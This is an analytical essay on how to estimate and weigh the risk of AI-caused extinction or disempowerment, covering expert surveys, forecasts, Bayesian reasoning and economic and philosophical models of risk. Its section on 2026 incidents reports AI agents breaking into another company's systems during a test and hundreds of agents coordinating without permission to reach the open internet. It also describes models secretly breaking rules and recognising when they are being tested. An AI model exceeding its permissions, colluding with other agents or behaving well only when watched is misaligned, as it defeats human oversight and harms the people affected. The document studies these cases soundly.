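AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For its newest survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

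Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less, a quarter gave 25 percent or more, and some gave as much as 100 percent. The mean is higher than the median because a few very high answers pull it up. For example, if five researchers answer 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent, their median is 10 and their mean is 18.2.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the previous survey, which covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median answer to the same question was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. So the median doubled in little over a year while the mean hardly moved. People often give round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from one to the other.

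Neither figure assumes that superhuman AI will arrive. A researcher who thought it was impossible could answer 0 without any opinion about how it would behave. Another question in the 2023 survey asked people to suppose that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Of those who answered, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

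In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's population died within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid.

In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. With the most extreme tenth left out, individual answers still ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

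| Who answered | What they estimated | Did the question assume very capable AI? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | No | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | No | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Yes, by 2030 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | No, slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
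| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | No | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | No | 0.38% |

The tournament's figures are now mainly of historical interest. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT came out. They also badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). This makes their forecasts of AI progress less credible, but we can't tell from it whether they were also wrong about what very capable AI would do.

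None of these surveys gives separate probabilities for war with AI, a benign outcome and the futures in between. "Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment" could cover a war, a quiet takeover or gradual disempowerment. The question about deaths would count a pandemic that terrorists started with the help of AI, but not a permanent dictatorship that killed few people. Under Grey and Segerie's definitions, losing 10 percent of the population would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover.

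The panel also gave the closest thing to a forecast for the futures in between. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040, compared with a 5 percent chance of mass death by 2050. These outcomes are very different, since an authoritarian country can become democratic again, but experts seem to find political damage from AI much easier to imagine than a war of extermination.

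### Why the numbers are so far apart

Some of the disagreement arises because studies define "catastrophe" differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them to have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, where "catastrophic" could mean a loss of $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent, but those experts were considering the deaths of more than 800 million people, so the two estimates could both be right.

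The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a median of about 50 percent before it began, on a question adapted from one by AI Impacts. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. AI researchers who answer a survey about the future may also differ from the 90 percent who ignore it, though the direction is less obvious. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

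Company insiders have given some of the highest figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The same month, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Insiders see unreleased systems and know how carefully their companies test them. But their estimates may be high partly because people who were already worried about AI chose to work at these companies.

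AI systems' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' question. The median was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The answers are probably not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, including reports of what human experts say.

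Much of the disagreement would remain even if everybody answered the same question. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses have burned down, but no species has ever built something better than itself at every task. We can only reason from analogies:

- Working horses mostly disappeared once engines could replace them, but horses could not own property or vote.
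- Many colonised peoples lost their land to stronger newcomers. Siam, however, stayed independent between British and French territories, and no colonised people had designed the colonisers.
- Earlier automation caused no lasting mass unemployment, but those machines could not do everything and had no goals.

Comparisons with horses and colonised peoples suggest that weaker parties fare badly, while comparisons with earlier automation suggest that people adapt. To choose between these analogies, we already need a view on whether AI will have its own goals and whether people will keep their legal rights, and those two questions are most of what we are trying to answer.

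If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 percent chance and about ten of them happen, we have some reason to trust their next 10 percent forecast. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this method fails for human extinction, since nobody would be around to check the forecast. He also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

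*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which Narayanan co-wrote, argues that estimates of extinction risk don't come from any validated method, and that governments should not impose costly policies based on figures they can't justify to the public. The essay compares these estimates to two people announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, in which case we would ignore the number and ask for their evidence.

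The criticism of precise numbers seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust the difference between 5 and 10 percent. But treating the risk as zero would be just as much of a guess. A government that allows a new technology is acting on some view of how dangerous the technology is, whether or not it writes down a number.

Smaller disasters could partly test forecasts of extinction. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, with half of that probability falling before 2035. We will be able to check whether such forecasts are roughly right, but how much that tells us about extinction depends on whether small and large disasters have the same causes. A software error at a power station may have very little in common with an AI that deliberately seizes control.

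### Long stories and many routes

Without past cases to count, people often reason from stories, and they can easily misjudge how likely a story is. Suppose a war with AI requires five things: companies build superhuman AI, its goals conflict with ours, nobody corrects those goals in time, the AI becomes strong enough to fight, and the two sides fail to make a deal. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the story is probably false even though each step is likely.

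Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, even though it can only make the story less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave a higher probability, although relations could have broken off for many other reasons. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to picture.

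This matters for *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how AI companies automate their own research and must decide near the end of 2027 whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, developers slow down and build AI they can control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The narrative can help readers see how one event might lead to another, but its vivid detail is not evidence that the events will happen. Having two endings also doesn't make each one 50 percent likely, and neither ending describes gradual disempowerment.

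CFG's *The future of AI* offers a wider range of five scenarios, with two endings each. The scenarios vary how fast AI improves and whether one organisation or many control it, and in one of them progress stalls. CFG presents them as a way for governments to test their policies against different futures. This use of scenarios is more modest and probably better, because a policy that would fail in several different futures is worth changing even if none of them is likely to happen exactly as written.

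However, the same arithmetic can make disaster look more likely. Suppose each of the five kinds of deadly event in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy had a 10 percent chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding all five would be 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the chance of at least one would be about 41 percent.

The answer depends heavily on whether these events are independent. If all five happened only in worlds where governments had failed to cooperate, and always happened together there, the chance of at least one would be 10 percent. If no two could happen together, it would be 50 percent. The steps of the war story can also depend on one another. A world that failed to correct an AI's goals might also be bad at making deals with it. If the first step had an 80 percent chance and each of the others had a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened,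 the whole story would have a 65 percent chance instead of 33 percent.

People can reach very different conclusions without disagreeing about any single fact. Those who describe disaster as a chain of steps that must all happen tend to estimate a low probability of disaster, while those who describe safety as a chain, in which companies, governments and AI systems must all behave well, tend to estimate a high one. Calculating the probability both ways is a useful check, but it won't give a reliable figure if the inputs are guesses.

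### Why more capable AI does not settle the question

AI improved very quickly in 2026, and many people took this as a sign that disaster was more likely. Rapid progress can raise the overall chance of disaster without changing the chance that superhuman AI would be hostile if it arrived. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI this century and a 20 percent chance that it would then be hostile, which makes the overall chance of a hostile outcome 10 percent. If impressive new results raise the chance of superhuman AI to 80 percent and the chance that it would be hostile stays at 20 percent, the overall chance of a hostile outcome rises to 16 percent. The chance of superhuman AI without a hostile outcome also rises, from 40 percent to 64 percent.

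In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results by AI. We would expect AI to become good at mathematics whether it eventually led to war, dictatorship or a comfortable retirement for humanity, so the results are almost no evidence for any one of these over the others. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) urges similar caution about AI systems that improve their own code. It accepts that these systems can make changes that help them make further changes, but argues that this alone doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

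Evidence should change the estimated odds of the outcomes only if it is more likely under one than under another. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible futures with superhuman AI are hostile, and that AI systems misbehave in tests in 60 percent of the hostile futures and 30 percent of the rest. Misbehaviour then occurs in 12 hostile futures and 24 others. Someone who observes it should put the chance of a hostile outcome at 12 out of 36, or 33 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using evidence.

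| What we observe | How likely it is if the outcome will be hostile | How likely it is otherwise | Chance of a hostile outcome, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Misbehaviour, strongly linked to hostility | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Misbehaviour, weakly linked to hostility | 0.55 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Good behaviour, hard for a hostile AI to fake | 0.4 | 0.7 | 12.5% |
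| Good behaviour, easy for a hostile AI to fake | 0.65 | 0.7 | 19% |

The *speed* of improvement is a partial exception. Members of the institute's panel argued that rapid progress gives governments less time to adapt, and in Goldstein's model sudden shifts in power make war more tempting. However, part of the panel's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress must come from how powerful AI is rather than how fast it improves, because in the slow scenario AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant.

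### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026 AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

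These incidents are much better evidence than a high score in mathematics, because they show what AI systems do when they can either respect a limit or ignore it. They make it harder to believe that AI will stay within its instructions by default. But an agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task may have no goal beyond that task. For a hostile outcome, the AI would also need lasting goals that conflict with ours, and developers would have to fail to correct them before it grew too strong to stop.

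Developers also run so many tests that some serious misbehaviour was likely even in a world that eventually learns to build safe AI. For these reasons, the evidence seems closer to the weak link in the table than to the strong one. Someone who had been confident that AI agents would never do this should change their mind more, but mostly about how careful developers are and how reliable current training is.

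Counting each incident separately would be a mistake. Five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the outcome will be hostile as if it will not, would raise a 20 percent chance of a hostile outcome to 89 percent. If all five incidents happened because companies train their agents in much the same way, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which would raise the chance to about 33 percent.

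The coordination between agents may be the most informative part. Barnett's peaceful scenario depends on AI systems being unable or unwilling to act together against humans, and hundreds of agents cooperating without permission is some evidence against that assumption. The evidence is limited because agents from one company working on similar tasks have much less to disagree about than rival systems that own property.

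Other results are more encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. In later tests, OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke the rules in 0.4 percent of cases, down from 13 percent before the training. This would be quite reassuring if a hostile outcome required AI that can't be trained out of such behaviour.

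However, the trained models also became more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. A hostile AI that knew it was being tested would have good reason to behave well, so a safe AI would be only slightly more likely to do so. This is the difference between the last two rows of the table. Better ways to see how a model reaches its decisions could strengthen the evidence. OpenAI describes its newest model as safer than earlier ones, but an analyst quoted in the Bloomberg article says it may also be less transparent.

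Obedient AI would make war with AI less likely, but it could make permanent rule by a few people more likely. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to hostile AI, 20 percent to permanent rule by a few people and 60 percent to a benign outcome. If excellent results in alignment research halve the chance of hostile AI and leave the ratio between the other two unchanged, the chance of rule by a few people rises to 22.5 percent. It should perhaps rise further, because people plotting a coup would need AI that reliably follows orders.

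## How can outcomes of such different value be compared?

Even if everyone agreed that superhuman AI had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction and would otherwise make people ten times richer, they could still disagree about whether to build it. A hungry person might accept a gamble that a comfortable person would refuse, and someone else might care most about the generations who would never be born if humanity died out. To make the choice, people need to decide how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, as well as how likely it is.

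### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a society that can use AI to make consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but runs some risk of extinction each year it does so. How long it should continue depends on how much people value staying alive. Jones uses a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or about $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

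Economists usually infer such figures from how people treat small risks. A value of $10 million means a typical worker wants about $1,000 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. It doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for $10 million, and applying the figure to the death of everyone takes it far beyond the small risks it was inferred from.

If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1 percent of something worth six times consumption, or 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so the society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent and the society should never start.

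Even at 1 percent it should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. In this model, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3, a quarter as much.

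| Risk aversion | Years of using AI, at 1% risk a year | Consumption is multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones says he made up the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent, so the table is no guide to policy. But it shows that two people who agree on every fact about AI could accept risks that differ by a factor of eight, because they disagree about the value of being rich.

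A one-off gamble makes the reason easier to see. In Jones's model, the well-being that a person gets from a year of life is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's average set at 1, and γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. Death counts as 0. The constant ū is set so that a year of life today is worth six times consumption, which means it equals 6, 7 or 6.5 when γ is 1, 2 or 3.

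Suppose that AI either kills everyone at once or permanently multiplies consumption by ten, and that consumption stays the same without it. The gamble breaks even when (1 − risk) × u(10) = u(1).

| Risk aversion | Well-being now | Well-being at ten times the consumption | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if consumption became infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | Anything below 100% |
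| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

With a coefficient of 2, winning raises a person's well-being from 6 to 6.9, while losing reduces it to zero. Someone who already has food, a home and a holiday gains little from a tenth car, and no amount of money can raise well-being above 7. Infinite consumption therefore justifies only slightly more risk than a tenfold increase.

Jones's own figures for a one-off gamble are lower still. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9 percent with a coefficient of 3. In this version, people get richer even without AI, only more slowly, so they have less to gain from it.

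Poorer people have more to gain. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 26 percent risk for a tenfold increase, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6 percent. But this assumes that everyone's consumption rises tenfold, which is doubtful if human labour is obsolete and a few people own the machines. A person of average means whose consumption rose by only a third would break even at a 4 percent risk. Someone who expected to lose their wages and get nothing in return should accept no risk.

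### Longer lives

An AI that could speed up growth so much might also speed up medical progress. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with a coefficient of 3.

The jump is so large because in this model extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra cars do. Someone who would refuse even a 5 percent risk of death for great wealth might reasonably accept a 25 percent risk for another century of life. Quoting Jones's first, more cautious set of results without the second could therefore mislead.

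The model probably makes the gamble look better than it is. It assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI, so it attributes all gains in lifespan to AI. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same result in 50 years, AI would only make it happen sooner. Jones also points out that his calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the risk of everyone dying is much worse, because the survivors of a disaster can rebuild and have children.

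### If future generations count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concludes that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should care far more about safety than about how soon we settle space. He estimates that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 biological humans at a time, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Even so, that is a tiny part of a future that might last for billions of years, all of which would be lost if humanity went extinct. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it, so it would be worth waiting that long to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

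Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. People can apply the rule without working out how good each acceptable future would be.

That is also its main weakness. In an example from Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, a world government could reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5 percent less valuable. If the best future is worth 100, keeping things as they are is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 and the world government is worth 95, yet Maxipok recommends the world government. According to MacAskill and Assadi, the rule works only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. A commenter defended the rule by quoting Bostrom's description of it as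 at best a rule of thumb, which should therefore be judged by how often it gives good advice. The world government example suggests that its advice gets worse once the remaining risk of extinction is small.

Waiting has risks even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, because a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and the other dangers together have a 0.1 percent chance each year. Another year's delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the two kinds of risk and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be rational for humanity as a whole.

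In Jones's calculations with a coefficient of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, as Bostrom's argument would suggest. But Jones finds another exception if AI also halves the death rate. The acceptable risk then rises to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends heavily on assuming that nobody would ever find another way to lengthen life. If people would find one without AI in a century, the gamble would benefit only the generations born before then, but losing it would still prevent all later generations from living.

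### If only people now alive count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. Extinction is then terrible because it kills 8 billion people, and the absence of their possible descendants doesn't make it worse. Delaying superintelligence also becomes a serious harm, since about 170,000 people die every day and a well-behaved superintelligence might be able to save most of them.

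In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this view to see what follows from it. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. He objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play can expect to be fine.

In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

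The 97 percent figure is a good reason to doubt that life expectancy is the right thing to maximise. As Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once. He allows for this in later versions by making additional years count for somewhat less. Valuing a lifespan at its length raised to the power of 0.74, roughly the curvature he uses, makes 1,400 years worth 14 times as much as 40 instead of 35 times, and lowers the threshold only to 93 percent. The threshold would fall much further for someone who thought 70 or 80 years made a full life. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that life seems complete by old age mainly because old age is now so often painful and lonely.

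The choice is also usually about when to build superintelligence, since waiting gives researchers time to make it safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is over nine years. Very slow progress in safety favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the safety work is soon finished. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing briefly before using it widely. During the pause, researchers would have the real system to test.

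About 62 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths among people now alive. If superintelligence could prevent all ordinary deaths, then counting only people now alive, it would be worth waiting at most about 16 months to reduce the risk by one point. For a utilitarian who counts future generations equally, it would be worth waiting roughly 10 million years.

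People now alive would disagree with one another too. Suppose ten years of safety work would cut the risk from 20 percent to 5. Bostrom's formula gives the following life expectancies:

| Years left without superintelligence | Life expectancy if it launches now | Life expectancy if it launches in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,120 years | 1,135 years |
| 10 | 1,120 years | 496 years |

The first person gains slightly from waiting, while the second would probably die before the launch. Bostrom argues that a society that prioritises its worst-off members should move faster than the average person would like, because old, sick and poor people have the least to lose. But he acknowledges that people also care about their children and grandchildren, and that their narrow self-interest may be a poor guide to what they want.

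In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65, so his objection seems to be partly about the size of the risk. Other critics could accept every number and still object that nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people whether they want to take that risk. A heart patient can refuse surgery without stopping anyone else from having it, but everyone would have to take the risk from AI together.

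### If AI systems have well-being

Bostrom's estimate of 10^23 people covers only biological humans. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that a century's delay would lose about 10^38 lives if computers could run minds with experiences like ours. In that case, almost all the value of the future could depend on beings that are not human.

The well-being of AI systems could change how outcomes rank. Human control would look much worse if obedient AI systems suffered. Suppose 8 billion people each have a well-being of 5, and a trillion AI systems that work for them each have a well-being of −0.1. The people contribute 40 billion and the AI systems −100 billion, so this apparently benign future has less total well-being than an empty universe. An AI takeover could look better if the AI systems that replaced us had good lives, because the value of 0 that Jones gives extinction would then be too low.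 Someone who cared only about total well-being might even prefer such a takeover to human survival, which many people would treat as a reason to reject judging outcomes by total well-being alone.

Nobody knows whether AI systems could feel anything, and it is unclear how to count them. A thousand identical copies of a contented AI might have a thousand times as much well-being as one copy, or the same amount. Ruan bases a theory of economic value on human flourishing, but says that credible evidence of AI sentience would require revising whose flourishing counts. Anyone who leaves AI systems out of the calculation is assuming that they feel nothing or that their feelings don't count.

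### Well-being against self-government

Even if we knew whose lives counted, we would still need to know what makes a life go well. Carvalho writes that oligarchy and tyranny based on AI "may not be much better than AI Armageddon". In Jones's model they would be far better, because everyone would still be alive and might even be rich. The model measures outcomes by consumption and survival, so freedom matters only if it affects one of them.

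The dispute over benevolent takeover depends on the same choice. Suppose one plan gives a 95 percent chance of life under a kind AI that nobody can remove, and another gives an 80 percent chance of a free and equally comfortable future. Both lead to extinction if they fail. Let the free future be worth 100, extinction 0, and life under the AI some number b. The first plan is better if 0.95 × b is more than 80, so b must be above about 84. A person who rates life under the AI at 90 will choose the first plan and a person who rates it at 70 will choose the second, and no discovery about AI will show which of them is right.

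We might try to estimate b from what people do. Soldiers have died for their country's independence, and millions of workers have moved to rich autocracies for better pay. But soldiers usually hope that others will live to enjoy the freedom, and migrants can often go home. Neither group has chosen a permanent arrangement for all their descendants. People's judgements would also depend on what they were used to, so a generation that grew up under an AI ruler might rate that life much more highly than we do.

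Some people may have no exact value for b. Someone who can't decide between the kind ruler and risky independence may still be undecided if we add a slightly better climate to one of them. If the two had been exactly equal, the better climate would have decided the choice. Philosophers use such cases to argue that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other.

Ruan treats value as having several dimensions rather than a single scale, and some of these dimensions have critical thresholds. Below such a threshold, no amount of another good can make up for the shortfall, so extra wealth could not compensate people for losing all control over their lives. This matches what many people believe, but someone still has to choose each threshold. If the threshold for self-government were 50, a society at 49 would fail however healthy and happy it was, and one at 51 would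 pass. The approach also gives no way to choose between a plan that puts survival below its threshold and one that puts freedom below its threshold.

### Choosing without an agreed scale

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty. The example below uses invented scores out of 100 for three policies and assumes the probability shown for each of the three situations.

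| Policy | AI would be safe (60%) | AI would be hostile (20%) | A few people would use AI to seize power (20%) | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build it as fast as possible | 100 | 0 | 10 | 62 |
| Delay it for safety work and new laws | 70 | 25 | 45 | 56 |
| Never build it | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

A person who maximises expected value chooses the option with the highest average outcome, which here means building AI as fast as possible. This rule works well for an insurer, whose good and bad luck even out over thousands of policies, but humanity would get only one attempt.

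The rule also lets a tiny chance of a vast outcome outweigh everything else. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* accepts that a 1 percent chance of an astronomically large good could be astronomically valuable, and the same reasoning applies to far smaller chances. If a project had a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10^23 lives, its expected value would be 100 billion lives, which is more than everyone on Earth. If the chance were one in a thousand trillion, the expected value would be only 100 million lives. The decision depends on which probability is correct, and no one can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know.

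One remedy is to put a ceiling on value, as Jones's model does for a single life when risk aversion is above 1. But near the ceiling, it would hardly matter whether another billion people lived well. Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. But if we ignored any risk below one in a million, a laboratory could run 10,000 experiments, each with a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone, and we would overlook a total risk of about 0.5 percent.

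A cautious person might compare only the worst results, which are 0, 25 and 35, and never build AI. In a more realistic table, every policy could end in extinction, because a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy even a world without superhuman AI, so this rule would give no clear answer. The rule also ignores how unlikely the worst case is and how much people would give up to avoid it. And it requires agreement about which case is worst. Someone who thinks lasting slavery is worse than extinction might take greater risks with human survival to prevent a dictatorship.

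A third approach looks for policies that do acceptably in every situation. If 25 is good enough, delay and a permanent ban both pass, and delay has the higher average. This seems the most sensible rule when nobody trusts the probabilities, and it can sometimes let people with different values agree on a policy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) take a somewhat similar approach in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, and derive considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy.

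But the rule requires people to decide what is acceptable, and their disagreement about values returns there. If the pass mark rises from 25 to 30, delay fails and only the ban passes. At 40, every policy fails. The result also depends on which situations people thought to include. If nobody had thought of a few people using AI to seize power, the table would leave out dictatorship.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

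All of these rules assume that we know roughly what each policy would lead to. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the worry that we never do, because an action's unforeseen effects over centuries could easily be larger than the planned ones.

Greaves thinks our ignorance of an action's long-run effects is harmless in some cases. Helping a stranger across the road might change whom they meet and lead, generations later, to the birth of a tyrant. But walking past could do the same, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out. In harder cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

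A pause in AI development is probably a case of this kind. It could give researchers time to prevent a disaster, but Bostrom's paper on timing lists more than a dozen ways it could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Computers would keep improving, so progress could be dangerously sudden when the pause ended. Enforcement might need a global authority that later became a tyranny, or the pause might become permanent by default. The reasons for and against a pause don't obviously cancel out.

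Suppose we can say only that a pause could do anything from reducing the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points to increasing it by 2. For someone who counts future generations as Bostrom's utilitarian does, its effect would be equivalent to anything from gaining 30 million years to losing 20 million. The lives that AI might have saved during the pause are negligible in comparison, although they are the only part of the calculation that we can estimate with any confidence.

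Considering only foreseeable effects would mean ignoring future generations because they are hard to help, without showing that they don't matter. Requiring a policy to come out ahead on every reasonable estimate would rule out most policies. Cluelessness doesn't justify leaving things as they are either, because the long-run effects of continuing to build AI are just as hard to foresee. Cluelessness is less of a problem for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, because most of what happens to them will happen within a century.
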